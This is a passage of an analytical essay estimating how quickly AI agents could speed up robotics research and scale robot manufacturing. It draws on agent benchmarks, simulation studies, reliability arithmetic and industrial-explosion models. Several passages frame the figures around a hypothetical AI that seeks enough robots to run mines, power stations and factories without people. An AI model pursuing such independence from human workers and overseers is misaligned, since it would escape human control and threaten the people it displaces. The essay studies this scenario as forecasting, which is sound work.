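A library can also lower a model's score. GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 46.9% to 42.4% on RoboLab when it used its own library, which contained mostly recipes for locating objects and few checks of the grasp. It scored 60.6% with a library that Opus 5 had written. One model can therefore use experience that another has stored as code, with almost no extra work. An AI that controlled many robots could have its best model practise and then share the resulting library across the robots.

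Choosing which version of a robot policy to keep is hard because every measurement is noisy. Yu (2026), in *You Don't Need To Stay in The Loop*, describes an agent that manages the training of a robot policy in simulation. In one five-day campaign, the agent measured a 63% success rate for one version and never found a better one. After 1,200 further trials, that version's measured rate was 56.5%.

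The error is about what statistics would predict. If a policy succeeds with probability $p$, a test of $n$ trials has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

which is about 5 percentage points for $p = 0.565$ and $n = 100$. The best of 27 equally good versions will on average look about 10 points better than it is. An agent that runs hundreds of experiments will collect many such lucky winners.

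Yu then compared ways of choosing among eight saved versions from one training run. Taking the last version gave 60.0% on tasks set aside for the final test. A person who took the version with the best measured score would have got 54.0%, and Yu's automated rules got between 50.0% and 53.9%. His strictest rule almost never replaced a version with one that wasn't better, but it scored lowest. He points out that this training run kept improving until the end, which is the most favorable case for taking the last version. The agent let Yu leave the experiment running, but it didn't choose versions any better than he could have.

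### Tasks the agents hadn't practised

SEAR's agents did far worse as the tests became less like what they had practised. The table shows the averages for Claude Opus 5 in simulation.

| Test | Code policy | Trained vision-language-action model |
|---|---|---|
| New starting positions in practised tasks | 87.8% | 73.2% |
| The same tasks with changed scenes or hardware faults | 59.7% | 55.3% |
| New tasks in the same simulator | 33.3% | 43.1% |
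| New tasks in a new simulator | 28.7% | 10.2% |

For the two lower rows, Opus 5 explored the new scenes without knowing what the tasks would be. It then read the instruction and wrote one new code policy, with no chance to practise and without reusing the policies that scored 87.8%. When it knew the RoboLab tasks and could practise each one for two hours, it scored 68.0% in the same simulator as the 28.7% result. Most of the fall from 87.8% to 28.7% therefore came from the lack of directed practice. An AI that had time to rehearse each job would be in a much better position than one whose robots had to get an unfamiliar repair right the first time.

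Routines for gripping and moving carried over to other tasks and simulators, but solutions to particular tasks didn't. At four points during one exploration, Wang, Li and colleagues froze and tested the general program that Opus 5 was building. Its success rate on scenes Opus 5 hadn't explored rose from 5.8% to 22.5%. The final program averaged 52% on unexplored tasks that needed only routines Opus 5 had mastered, and 1% on those that needed a routine it had never got to work, such as taking an object out of a container.

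Code policies and trained networks also failed in different ways. A code policy converts pixels into positions based on an assumed camera location. When someone moved the main camera, the code's success rate fell to 9%, while the trained model's was 69%. Under faults that didn't affect this camera, such as worn gripper pads, the code still succeeded 90% of the time because it located the object again before each movement.

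### Frozen programs and live control

On hardware, each agent in SEAR had up to 12 hours to practise each of five tasks with a pair of robot arms. To test code policies, the researchers froze the program and ran it once in each of ten scenes an operator had arranged. They used five scenes for live control because each attempt took longer. Every entry in the table comes from a single practice run, so another run could give quite different numbers.

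| Physical task | Fable 5.1, frozen code | GPT-6 Astra, frozen code | Opus 5, frozen code | Fable 5.1, live | GPT-6 Astra, live |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put a banana in a bowl | 70% | 50% | 80% | 100% | 80% |
| Push-T | 100% | 60% | 40% | 100% | 100% |
| Turn a cup upright | 70% | 50% | 40% | 20% | 100% |
| Stack blocks | 71% | 17% | 18% | 52% | 60% |
| Spell "SEAR" with letters | 40% | 30% | 0% | 60% | 100% |
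| Average | 70.2% | 41.4% | 35.6% | 66.4% | 88.0% |

Partial successes count as half, and the stacking score is the tower's height as a share of ten blocks. GPT-6 Astra's average more than doubled when it controlled the robot live. In at least 9 of its 25 live episodes, it used a new image to notice and correct a mistake. Fable 5.1 gained nothing from live control, probably because it hardly used the option. It wrote scripts that issued 99% of its commands, and it looked at only one image for every seven arm movements.

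The frozen programs failed mostly because of the agents' own restrictions. In 87 of 116 failed or partial attempts, the robot stopped at a limit, rule or motion its agent had chosen, typically after one bad experience during practice. For example, Fable 5.1 had decided that an arm could reach no farther than 0.49 metres. That was true with the gripper pointing straight down, but tilting it by 15 degrees extended the reach to 0.56 metres. These failures were in the software, so a more careful agent could have avoided them with the same arms.

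Doing well in practice also didn't guarantee doing well in the test. Six of the code-policy practice runs ended early because the robot had succeeded ten times in a row. Only one of the six programs then succeeded in all ten test scenes, and two succeeded in just four. Besides the easy starting positions, luck may have contributed to the practice streaks, since a robot that succeeds 80% of the time needs only about 42 attempts, on average, to get ten successes in a row.

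Live control is slow. Live attempts in SEAR took a median of 12.8 minutes of robot time, compared with 3.8 minutes for a frozen program. In PyRUA-REAL, a frozen program stacked five blocks and reset the scene in 3.0 minutes, while an agent that wrote code during the task took 13.7 minutes, including 10.6 minutes of thinking. A faster language model could remove most of that delay, so the slowness may be temporary.

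Live control by a model may still be worth the delay for delicate work. PyRUA-REAL's agents wrote programs that could run on their own for seven of eight physical tasks, taking from 1.5 hours for putting blocks in a bowl to 45 hours for Push-T. On the eighth task, plugging in an Ethernet cable, the scripted version failed all four attempts, but a version in which GPT-6 Astra made decisions between programmed movements succeeded in 10 of 17. Seating a bearing is probably more like plugging in a cable than putting blocks in a bowl.

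PyRUA-REAL reports a 91.1% success rate across the eight physical tasks, but that figure pools attempts made while the code was still changing, so it doesn't measure any finished program. It also reports an average of 84.4% for frozen programs on 42 simulated tasks, with five groups of tasks weighted equally. But three of the groups scored 74%, 56% and 41%, which would limit the average to about 74% even if the other two were perfect, so at least one of the simulation figures must be wrong.

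None of these tasks needs much finger dexterity, but SEAR includes a demonstration that does. Fable 5.1 learned to control a robot hand with 22 joints and, within 2.5 hours, could type digits on a number pad at more than five keys per second. It then typed the first 100 digits of pi three times with one error in total. Typing is repetitive and the keys stay in place, so it is much easier than working inside a pump. Still, the demonstration shows that an agent can learn to coordinate a complicated hand without a dataset of human demonstrations.

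### What agents have automated so far

Anthropic's Project Fetch gives some idea of how quickly the human share of robot programming is shrinking. In the original experiment, from August 2025, only the human team that had Claude Opus 4.1 made substantial progress towards the final goal of getting a robot dog to find and fetch a ball by itself. In June 2026 Anthropic published a sequel in which Claude Opus 4.7 did the programming. Benzinga's *Anthropic Makes 'Fetch' Happen As New Claude Models Beat Human Teams* reports that the researcher mainly connected a laptop to the robot, entered the first prompt, and approved commands and each move to the next task.

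Opus 4.7 was about 20 times faster than the previous year's best human team, according to the announcement reproduced in Backlist's *Anthropic’s Project Fetch* (2026). Oracore's *Anthropic’s robodog test shows physical agentic AI is arriving* adds that the model completed every task that at least one human team had finished. The dog still failed to fetch the ball. Much of the work in Project Fetch is connecting to sensors and writing control software, which a coding model should be good at, but the last part requires the robot to deal with a moving ball.

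Agents can now do most of the work of improving a robot's policy once someone has specified the task and supplied a reliable test of success. They can run the experiments, diagnose many of the failures and save code that helps with later tasks. This work is a large part of what robotics engineers do when they install a robot for a customer. People still choose the tasks, usually define or check success, and set up the hard cases that agents would not otherwise practise.

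There is much less evidence that agents can find new methods. In the walking experiments, Claude's most useful rewards came from public code that people had written. In one of PyRUA-REAL's simulated tasks, the agent overlooked a suitable vision model until a person suggested it. Agents do invent useful tactics. When no human help was available, a PyRUA-REAL agent learned to push hard-to-grasp disks to where the gripper could reach them, and later reused the trick in tic-tac-toe. But that is a much smaller discovery than a new way to train robots or to give them a sense of touch.

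Hardware design is further behind. None of these agents changed a robot's motors, fingers or sensors, but Wang, Li and colleagues mention a newer benchmark, RLE-Bench, that tests coding agents on mechanical design as well as control. A better program can choose a better way to grip an object, as the harnesses in RoboArchitect did in simulation, but it can't make the gripper stronger or more durable.

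The agents have also done little to improve themselves as researchers. *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026) reserves the term "physical recursive self-improvement" for a robot that uses physical experience to improve both its performance and how it improves, so that later rounds of improvement become more effective. It notes that most existing systems only raise the robot's performance. A library of skills goes slightly further, since it can help an agent get good results sooner on later tasks.

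For now, AI agents get better at robotics research mainly when new language models come out. The five models that SEAR tested in simulation scored from 34 to 48 on a general capability index. On RoboLab without a library, the two models at 34 solved 18% and 23% of tasks, and Opus 5, at 48, solved 62%. Five models are too few to fit a curve, but the ranking by general ability matched the ranking on these robot tasks. One of the two weakest models couldn't process images, but it still beat the other on RoboLab by using separate vision tools. General AI progress can therefore improve robots by improving the agents that program them, even if the new models never control a robot.

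## What limits how fast AI could speed up robotics research

A better language model can read a log in seconds and write a training script in a minute, but a robot arm still takes just as long to push a block across a table. As agents get faster, waiting for robots will take up a growing share of each project. How far AI can speed up robotics research therefore depends on how much of the work is physical and how much of that physical work AI can avoid.

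### Thinking time and robot time

Let $f$ be the share of a project's time that goes to physical work, and suppose AI does everything else $s$ times faster. If the steps happen one after another, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{f + \frac{1-f}{s}}$$

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law and use it for programs that only partly benefit from extra processors. If a 100-day project includes 30 days of physical work, and AI does the other 70 days of work ten times faster, the project takes 30 + 7 = 37 days, which is 2.7 times faster. Even if the AI's thinking took no time at all, the project would still take 30 days, only a week less, so the speed-up can't exceed about 3.3 times.

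*ENPIRE*, the study in which coding agents ran experiments on eight robot stations, measured a quantity related to $f$ called "mean robot utilisation". This is the share of research time a robot spends running experiments. At 50% utilisation, for example, even an agent that thought instantly could finish the same experiments at most twice as fast. No agent kept its robot busy all the time. The robots stood idle while agents read logs, wrote code, debugged it or waited for the language model to respond.

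Some of this delay is easy to remove. According to *ENPIRE*'s project page, the coding agent Codex took 55 minutes to first succeed at a simplified version of the block-pushing task Push-T when it could view images directly, and 99 minutes when it had to rely on a separate program to describe them.

Robot utilisation is still a poor estimate of $f$ for robotics as a whole. It leaves out the time people spend setting up each task with the agents beforehand, and the time spent building and repairing the stations. Training a neural network on a graphics card counts as idle time for the robot, although faster thinking wouldn't shorten it. Utilisation also includes time the robot spends on useless experiments.

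The formula assumes that a faster researcher runs the same experiments as a slow one, but a better researcher could skip some of the useless ones. In one ENPIRE run, agents tried 86 ideas in about three hours to improve a policy that inserts pins into holes, and a few accounted for most of the progress. The best idea, number 37 on the list, penalised the policy for straying too far from recorded demonstrations and raised the team's average success rate by 10.8 percentage points. An agent with better judgement might have tried it much earlier and saved a lot of robot time.

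Agents can also save robot time by learning from earlier projects. ENPIRE's agents wrote a summary of what had worked for pin insertion, and later agents used it to learn how to insert graphics cards into a motherboard.

### Adding robots

A laboratory can also shorten the physical part by running experiments on several robots at once. If eight robots split the 30 days of physical work perfectly, the example project would take about 11 days instead of 37, for a total speed-up of 9.3 times.

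In ENPIRE, eight robots were only a little over twice as fast as one. Each station had its own agent, which tested its own ideas and copied successful code from the others. Going from one robot to eight cut the time for Push-T from about five hours to two, and the time for pin insertion from over 90 minutes to about 40. The total robot time for Push-T therefore rose from about 5 hours to 16. Robot utilisation fell as the fleet grew, because the agents spent more of their time summarising one another's work.

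This reading also used tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes. Token use per minute rose roughly in line with the number of agents up to four, then jumped at eight. As agents were added, the total number of tokens needed to reach a successful policy grew much faster than the time needed fell. This is roughly what we would expect if every agent reads every other agent's work, since four agents then have 12 reports to read between them and eight have 56. A single coordinator that summarised the results for everyone might avoid most of the extra token use. An AI with plenty of computing power and few robots might also accept it.

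These results can't be reliably extrapolated to large fleets, because the two Push-T times fit at least two very different curves. If about 69% of the work can be divided among robots and the rest can't, no number of robots will make it more than 3.2 times faster. But if every eightfold increase in robots makes the work 2.5 times faster, a thousand robots would make it 21 times faster. ENPIRE also tested only two tasks at these fleet sizes, and one robot could learn either of them in an afternoon. A task that takes months of practice might be much easier to divide among robots, or it might depend on a long series of experiments that each build on the last.

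### Proving that a robot is reliable

Even if an agent finds a very reliable policy quickly, it needs a lot of robot time to show that the policy is reliable. If a robot fails at a constant average rate of $\lambda$ per hour, the chance that it gets through $n$ hours without failing is $e^{-\lambda n}$. This chance falls to 5% when $\lambda n$ is about 3. So after $n$ hours without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is

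$$\lambda \le \frac{3}{n}$$

To show that a robot fails less than once in 10,000 hours, a laboratory needs about 30,000 hours of testing without a failure. Eight robots running day and night would take 156 days, and a thousand would take 30 hours.

| Claim to be shown | Testing needed, with no failures | Eight robots | A thousand robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less than one failure in 100 hours | 300 hours | 1.6 days | 18 minutes |
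| Less than one in 1,000 hours | 3,000 hours | 16 days | 3 hours |
| Less than one in 10,000 hours | 30,000 hours | 156 days | 30 hours |
| Less than one in 100,000 hours | 300,000 hours | 4.3 years | 12.5 days |

These are the best cases. A single failure during the test raises the requirement for the 10,000-hour claim from 30,000 hours to about 47,000. Strictly speaking, the count also restarts whenever the agent changes the policy, which is a problem because the method works by changing the policy constantly.

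Single actions are much quicker to test than a whole robot. Showing that a robot can seat a bearing at least 99.99% of the time takes about 30,000 attempts without a failure. At one minute per attempt, eight robots would finish in under three days. An agent could test its most important routines this way and leave the long test of the whole robot until the end. Or it might skip the long test and accept more risk than a company with customers could, though an AI about to rely on robots for its power supply would have good reason to be careful.

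Large fleets also can't reveal faults that take time to develop. A thousand robots that run for 30 hours each provide 30,000 hours of testing, but no gearbox has run for more than 30. If the gearboxes wear out after 2,000 hours, all thousand will pass. The same problem applies to cables that crack after many bends, grease that dries out, seals that corrode and batteries that lose capacity. The $3/n$ rule misses these faults because it assumes that an old robot is no more likely to fail than a new one.

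Engineers can speed up some kinds of ageing by running parts hotter, faster or under heavier loads. But they need to know what normally destroys the part, or the harsher test may break it in a way that would never happen in use. A very capable AI might be better at choosing such tests, especially if it had records from robots that had worn out.

Robots already at work can supply both the operating hours and the wear on the machines. Ambi Robotics, the parcel-sorting company that Goldberg co-founded, uses AI agents to analyse its sorting data and update its machines' behaviour. 张 (2026) reports in *AI智能体让机器人快速掌握新技能*, an article in the Chinese newspaper Science and Technology Daily, that the updates let each machine sort over 15,000 more parcels a year in tests, and that Ambi has installed them on about 30% of its American fleet. That is only about 40 extra parcels a day per machine, but the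 experiments run on machines that are already earning money.

### Replacing trials with simulation

Simulation is the main way to avoid physical trials. A simulated robot resets instantly, and thousands of copies can run at once. If simulation replaced 80% of the physical work in the 100-day example, and AI got through the simulated trials ten times faster as well, the project would take about 15 days instead of 37, even with a single robot.

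Simulators work best with rigid objects whose exact shape is already known. In *Flip Anything with Agentic Robotics Self-Learning* (2026), Claude Fable 5.1 wrote and repeatedly revised a program for turning over 24 objects with two robot arms. The model started with digital design files for the objects and the arms, and could read spatial information and the result of each attempt directly from the simulator. In a physical laboratory, it would have had to estimate much of this from camera images.

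A robot's own movements are also fairly easy to simulate, because its maker knows the length and weight of every part. Contact with objects is much harder to simulate, as Goldberg warned.

Friction is one example of why small errors in a simulator matter. Simulators often represent it with one number, $\mu$, and let an object slip when the sideways force exceeds $\mu$ times the force pressing the surfaces together. Two fingers that each press on a metal part with 20 newtons can hold about 2 kg if $\mu$ is 0.5, but only about 1.2 kg if a film of oil lowers $\mu$ to 0.3. A policy that always lifts a 1.5 kg part in a simulation where $\mu$ is 0.5 would therefore drop the same part in a factory if it had that film of oil on it.

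Soft materials are even harder to simulate. Six numbers describe the position and orientation of a rigid block, but a sponge or a cable can bend in so many ways that a simulator may need thousands. A soft material's stiffness can also change when it gets wet or warm.

Developers can partly protect a policy from such errors by training it in many versions of the simulation, each with different friction, weights and positions. ENPIRE cites DrEureka, a 2024 system in which a language model chose the range for each of these values. Training on varied simulations helps when the real value lies within the range, but it can't make up for an effect that the simulator leaves out, such as a bolt rusted into its thread.

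Evidence from 2026 is mixed on how well simulated practice carries over to physical robots. The paper *GaP* describes the Graph-as-Policy method, in which agents rehearse a robot program in simulation, rewrite it until it stops improving, and then move it to a physical robot. The paper reports success rates of 93 to 99% when objects are in varied positions, compared with about 20% for vision-language-action models. The method also matched engineers' hand-written code on a two-armed crate-washing task.

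But *Agent as Policy for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) tried GaP on different tasks, and GaP's programs failed to complete them on the physical robot. The researchers had reproduced the physical scenes in the simulator at the same scale, so a mismatch in size doesn't explain the failure. They were testing GaP as a rival to their own method, which gave them less reason to get the best out of it. Still, the result shows that rehearsal in simulation doesn't guarantee success, even on a carefully matched scene. For another rival method, ASPIRE, they kept refining the program on the physical robot after the simulation.

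An AI could improve the simulator each time the physical robot fails. 张 describes an experiment at the University of California, Berkeley, in which a robot had to wipe ink off a metal rod with a sponge. The researchers gave OpenAI's Astra model a video of a real robot and access to a simulator. In less than an hour it built a simulation of the task, including how the sponge deformed under pressure. Agents then used GaP to write and rehearse a program, which worked on the physical robot. In one test the robot had misjudged the rod's weight and knocked it over. The researchers gave the AI the video of the failure, and it corrected the simulation and the program.

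This suggests that robot time is much better used to find errors in a simulation than to repeat a trial thousands of times. The AI learned from one failure that its simulated rod had the wrong weight, and it could then practise in simulation with a better value as often as needed. But this was only one task, and the mistake was easy to see. If a bearing jams because its housing is slightly out of round, a video might show only that the bearing stopped moving.

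Agents that build simulators look less capable in a larger test. *Video2World* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave nine coding agents 222 assignments based on 189 videos of robots and people handling objects. Each assignment required the agent to build a simulated copy of the scene and program a robot to repeat the task inside it. The table shows the best three agents and a reference version that people helped build.

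| Builder | Simulations that ran | Tasks completed | Average error in object size |
|---|---|---|---|
| People and AI together | 100% | 58.8% | 0.4 cm |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 93.1% | 25.5% | 2.8 cm |
| Claude Opus 5 | 92.8% | 16.0% | 3.1 cm |
| GPT-6 Astra | 93.1% | 10.7% | 1.6 cm |

The other six agents all completed less than 5% of the tasks, so the newest models are improving quickly. But errors of 1.6 to 3.1 centimetres are very large for assembly work. The pins in ENPIRE, for example, had to go into 4-millimetre holes. In a factory, an AI could often avoid this problem by looking up the exact dimensions of each part.

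Tang and colleagues note that a simulated world can look more realistic and still work less well. GPT-6 Astra reproduced the size and shape of objects more accurately than Fable 5.1 but completed less than half as many tasks. Some of the failures may have come from the robot program rather than the simulated scene, because an agent needed both to complete a task. The test may also be too generous, because it shows whether a robot can do the task in simulation but not whether a policy trained there would work on a physical robot.

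### New hands, skins and muscles

Simulation and extra robots can speed up the search for a better control policy. They help less if the robot's body is the problem, since someone then has to invent a better part and make it. It is unclear how often the body is the problem, because people can already do many jobs by remotely controlling existing robots. It is most likely to be the problem in jobs that need strong and sensitive hands, which today's robots lack.

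The UK government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds ambitious research, has a programme to develop such parts. Inference Magazine uses the programme's projects to examine how much of hardware research consists of thinking.

Three of the projects concern touch. One group has made a material that conducts electricity in proportion to the force on it, and plans to combine it with strain and temperature sensors in an electronic skin. Another uses changes in voltage to detect where something is pressing on a surface, and the third uses changes in magnetic fields.

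Five more groups are working on artificial muscles. One stacks layers that contain liquid droplets and electrodes. A current compresses the droplets and makes the stack grip, which could suit finger joints. Another has a rubbery material that contracts like a muscle but currently needs a very high voltage. The other three are developing braided muscles driven by air or liquid, soft pouches that move fluid around, and synthetic muscle fibres.

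The last three projects would let robots use fewer gearboxes. One replaces a gearbox with an arrangement of magnets, one shrinks an existing magnetic actuator, and one uses clutches to send power from a single gearbox to several joints.

| Type of project | Mostly thinking | Making and testing |
|---|---|---|
| Touch sensors | Deciding where to put the sensors, given the wiring, flexibility and cost | Producing the skin, then pressing and bending it for weeks |
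| Artificial muscles | Proposing materials and shapes, and predicting how they will contract | Making samples, measuring their force and speed, and running them until they fail |
| Fewer gearboxes | Calculating magnetic forces and trading strength against weight | Machining and assembling the parts, then checking heat and wear |

AI would probably speed up these projects by very different amounts. Engineers can already calculate the force between magnets accurately, so an AI could compare thousands of arrangements before anyone made one. A new rubber is harder to predict, because its behaviour can depend on impurities and on exactly how it was mixed and cured. Inference Magazine points out that AI models of materials need experimental data for training and to narrow the search. It also says a simulation is unlikely to show how a sensor would hold up to a month of intense use.

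It concludes that very good AI should greatly reduce the number of design cycles but not eliminate them, and that the speed of making prototypes would then limit progress. It argues that robotics could progress very quickly only if every task in hardware research became an "intelligence problem".

That seems too strict, because AI could save years without removing the physical work. Imagine a robot hand that takes ten prototypes to get right, each needing two months of design, one month of manufacturing and one month of testing. The project takes 40 months. If AI makes the design work ten times faster, it still takes 22 months. If the AI's designs are also good enough to reduce the number of prototypes to three, it takes less than seven months. The AI could save more time by making several versions of the hand at once and testing them side by side, although it would need more workshops.

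The history of computer chips gives some evidence that extra thinking can greatly speed up hardware progress. Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025), which its publishers call a rough research note, estimates that each doubling of all the inputs to chip research has recently led to about five doublings of chip technology. The note assumes that human thinking makes up 60% of those inputs, so doubling the thinking alone would give about three doublings. After several adjustments, it estimates a roughly 65% chance that AI-driven chip design would produce accelerating progress.

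If thinking is 60% of the work and nothing can replace the other 40%, the speed-up formula gives a maximum speed-up of 2.5 times. Forethought's calculation instead assumes that thinking can partly substitute for physical inputs. A tenfold increase in thinking then counts as a fourfold increase in all inputs ($10^{0.6} \approx 4$), a thousandfold increase counts as 63-fold, and there is no ceiling. Thinking can substitute for experiments when it helps researchers choose better ones or learn more from each, but not when the only way to learn something is to make the part and wait.

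Robot hardware is probably between these two extremes, and closer to the formula's ceiling than chips are. Chip designers have mature simulators and decades of manufacturing data, while the developers of a new artificial muscle may have a few dozen samples. The 60% figure is an assumption about chips, and nobody seems to have a comparable estimate for robot hands.

Robots could eventually do more of the making and testing. One reader of Inference Magazine's essay expects people to do most of this physical work at first. The reader then expects a feedback loop between better research, robots, energy and factories, which gradually speeds up until it no longer needs people. In that case, research would still require physical work, but that work would no longer depend on how many technicians a laboratory could hire.

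A durability test would still have to run for as long as the wear takes to appear. To save time, an AI could start producing a new robot hand before the test ended and replace the hands that broke, but it would need enough factory capacity to make replacements for many of them.

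## From a working robot to an industry that needs no people

An AI that had designed a good robot would still have to make it in large numbers. To do without people altogether, it would need enough robots to run the mines, power stations, chip factories and robot factories. How long that takes depends mainly on how many robots exist at the start and how quickly that number can double.

### Robot production in 2026

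Factories already use millions of robots, mostly arms that stay in one place. In *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, the International Federation of Robotics (IFR) reports that 5 million industrial robots were at work in 2025. Factories installed more than 600,000 that year, 59% of them in China. The total in operation grew by 9%, a rate that would double it about every eight years. IFR expects annual installations to grow steadily, from 655,000 in 2026 to 806,000 in 2029.

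The humanoid business is far smaller but growing much faster. IFR counted about 7,000 sales for industrial and professional use in 2025, according to The Straits Times' *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide*. The consultancy Omdia estimated 13,000 shipments for all uses, as People's Daily Online's *Chinese firms lead global humanoid robot production in 2025* (2026) reports. The Chinese companies AgiBot and Unitree shipped about 70% of these, while Tesla, Figure and Agility shipped between 150 and 500 each.

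Counts of humanoid robots shipped in the first half of 2026 vary widely. WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026) gives 19,100, up from 5,100 a year earlier, and The Standard's *Global humanoid robot shipments surge 300pc in H1, led by Agibot* gives over 22,000. These figures come from two research firms, Smart Analytics Global and Counterpoint. Liao (2026), in *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push*, quotes a Chinese industry body that claims over 40,000 for China alone. Makers also disagree about what counts as a humanoid. Unitree, for example, objects to AgiBot including robots with wheels instead of legs. But even by the lowest count, shipments have been doubling about every six months.

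Few of these robots do ordinary work. According to Counterpoint figures reported in El Diario Web's *Se triplicaron los envíos de robots humanoides en un año* (2026), 34% go into entertainment, 27% into research and the production of training data, 19% into guiding visitors, 13% into manufacturing and 5% into logistics. Smart Analytics Global puts "industrial and commercial applications" above 70%, but that category may include shows and reception work. Chinese regulators are slowing stock-market listings of humanoid makers while they examine whether revenue from state-backed projects reflects real demand, according to The Standard's *Unitree's quarterly revenue surges 70pc in test for China's robotics sector*. The growth therefore shows that companies can build humanoids quickly, but it is much weaker evidence that the robots are useful.

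Dividing a company's revenue by the number of humanoids it shipped gives an upper limit on their average price. Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* reports that AgiBot had nearly $300 million in revenue in the first half of 2026 and shipped 9,700 humanoids, which puts the limit at about $31,000. Unitree's revenue for 2025 was $252 million, according to The Standard's *What is Unitree and why are China's humanoid robot makers racing*. Xinhua's *Unitree IPO draws spotlight to China's fast-growing humanoid robot sector* (2026) reports that it shipped over 5,500 humanoids that year, so the limit is about $46,000. The true average must be well below that, because Unitree also sells thousands of robot dogs.

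Low prices depend on suppliers. The Standard credits China's supply chains for motors, sensors and batteries with helping Unitree undercut foreign makers. By contrast, Таралеж's *Пет милиона робота вече работят във фабрики по целия свят* reports that Elon Musk has said nearly all the components of Tesla's Optimus humanoid are new and have no established supply chain.

A typical robot joint needs a motor with strong magnets, a precise gearbox or screw, and a chip to control it. If a humanoid has 30 such joints, a million humanoids need 30 million of each part, and a shortage of any one part delays the whole robot. Shipment totals don't show how quickly the makers of these parts could expand. Politics may slow them too. Global Times' *Unitree set for STAR Market listing on August 19* reports that in July 2026 the US communications regulator moved to add foreign-made advanced robotic equipment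 to its list of restricted products.

### Three stages of an industrial explosion

People still do much of the work of making robots and their parts. *The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025), which its authors call a rough research note, describes how production could speed up once AI does the thinking and robots gradually take over the physical work. They expect this to begin after an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves AI, and to go more slowly at first, because building a robot takes longer than copying software.

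In the first stage, AI directs human workers, like the labourers with cameras and earpieces whom Cotra imagines. It also improves whole production lines and coordinates large projects. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that physical output could rise about tenfold. Output would roughly double as average workers came closer to the best ones, triple as companies became about as well run as today's top firms, and double again as many office workers moved to manual jobs after AI took over their old ones. Multiplied together, these gains come to twelvefold, which Davidson and Hadshar round to about tenfold.

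That is probably too high. Top firms do better than average ones partly because they have better machines, which AI can't supply through an earpiece. Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge this and use a less extreme group of top firms, but some of the effect may remain. Doubling the number of workers also won't double output if they share the same machines. But even a threefold gain would help an AI that wanted more robots, and the AI could start without any. The gain would come only once, though, because there is a limit to how efficiently people can work.

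In the second stage, robots replace the workers. Factories make parts for one another's machines until the network as a whole can reproduce itself, so no single robot has to be able to copy itself. Humanoid robots would probably do much of this work at first, because most existing equipment suits human bodies, and later be replaced by more specialised machines. Growth then compounds, since each new factory can help build more factories.

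In the last stage, the machines become very small, because small things can reproduce faster. Bacteria can double in hours, fruit flies in days and rats in about six weeks. Davidson and Hadshar put the fastest possible doubling time for an industry at days or weeks.

They check this limit by extending present trends very far. If 5% of the sunlight reaching Earth powered humanoids that used 100 watts each, there could be 100 trillion of them, a billion times as many as the note's figure for today. Extending past cost trends over that increase gives a doubling time of a few hours in the middle case and less than a second in the most aggressive one. No factory could double in under a second, so at least the steepest trend must break down long before that. The calculation gives very little information about the first few doublings, which matter most for how soon an AI could do without people.

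### Two estimates of the first doubling time

The *robot doubling time* is the time in which the world's stock of robots and the machines that make them doubles. One way to estimate it is to compare the value of factories with what they produce. If a factory worth $1 billion adds $1 billion of value a year, all of it in the form of new machinery, it can reproduce itself in a year. Davidson and Hadshar apply this to American manufacturing in 2022, citing data from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis:

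$$\frac{\$5.4 \text{ trillion of capital}}{\$2.6 \text{ trillion of value added per year}} \approx 2.1 \text{ years}$$

The note gives both amounts in billions, but this must be a mistake, because the American economy produced about $26 trillion that year and manufacturing makes up about a tenth of it. The mistake doesn't affect the ratio.

Davidson and Hadshar then shorten the estimate to about a year or less, because they expect very capable AI to make factories two to four times as productive. The calculation leaves out the cost of human labour, but they think running factories day and night would more than make up for that.

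The simple division ignores two further effects that roughly cancel out. New machines can start making other machines before the doubling is complete, which shortens it, while old machines wear out, which lengthens it. If factories produce a share $g$ of their own value each year and lose a share $d$ to wear, the doubling time is

$$T = \frac{\ln 2}{g - d}$$

With $g = 0.48$, as in the American figures, and $d = 0.1$, this gives 1.8 years, close to the original 2.1.

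More seriously, the calculation covers only factories. Their materials and power come from mines, power stations and railways, which also have to grow. Suppose including them doubles the total capital to $10.8 trillion but raises yearly output by only $1 trillion, to $3.6 trillion. Dividing capital by output then gives three years instead of two. American factories also make a lot of food, medicine and other goods that robots don't need, and converting those factories to make machinery would take time.

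The note's other estimate asks how soon a humanoid could pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works day and night does three times as many hours, and Davidson and Hadshar assume that good AI control makes it twice as productive per hour. Its work is then worth $240,000 a year. If the robot costs $100,000 to make, it pays for itself in

$$\frac{\$100{,}000}{\$40{,}000 \times 3 \times 2} \approx 0.42 \text{ years, or 5 months}$$

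Davidson and Hadshar think this is too optimistic. The $100,000 includes only a small share of the factory's cost, which its owner may spread over ten years of production. An industry that doubles every year has to pay for new factories much sooner, so this part of the cost could be ten times as high. Factories also take one to two years to build, and a five-month doubling would require building them in weeks. These problems largely disappear if the doubling takes about two years, so Davidson and Hadshar lengthen the estimate to between one and two years. They then shorten it to about a year or less, because AI would remove the cost of the human thinking that goes into making robots.

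They give this method less weight than the first. The main text gives a doubling time of about a year, but the appendix concludes with "a few years, rather than months or decades," so one year is best read as the fast end of a plausible range.

The $240,000 figure assumes a robot much better than any that exists. In the experiment where people picked up pens using a pair of robot arms, they took about four times as long as with their bare hands. A robot that worked at a quarter of human speed, day and night, would do only $30,000 worth of work a year. If it cost $100,000, it would take more than three years to pay for itself. At AgiBot's price of $31,000, it would take about one year, so a low price could partly make up for slow work. But the robot would also have to last that long, and Figure's robot worked only 1,250 hours at BMW, equal to about seven weeks of nonstop operation.

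### A thousandfold increase

Robots may also become easier to make as companies make more of them. An *experience curve* describes how much a product's cost falls each time production doubles. If a robot's cost halves, the same factories can make twice as many, so the growth rate doubles.

Davidson and Hadshar found no trustworthy experience curve for robots, so they use other industries as a guide. Costs halve after 1 to 2.5 doublings of production in hardware industries, after 2 to 10 in energy, and after about three in the economy as a whole. Computer chips are an outlier at 0.2 doublings. Davidson and Hadshar conclude that the number of robots would probably double one to five times before its growth rate doubled.

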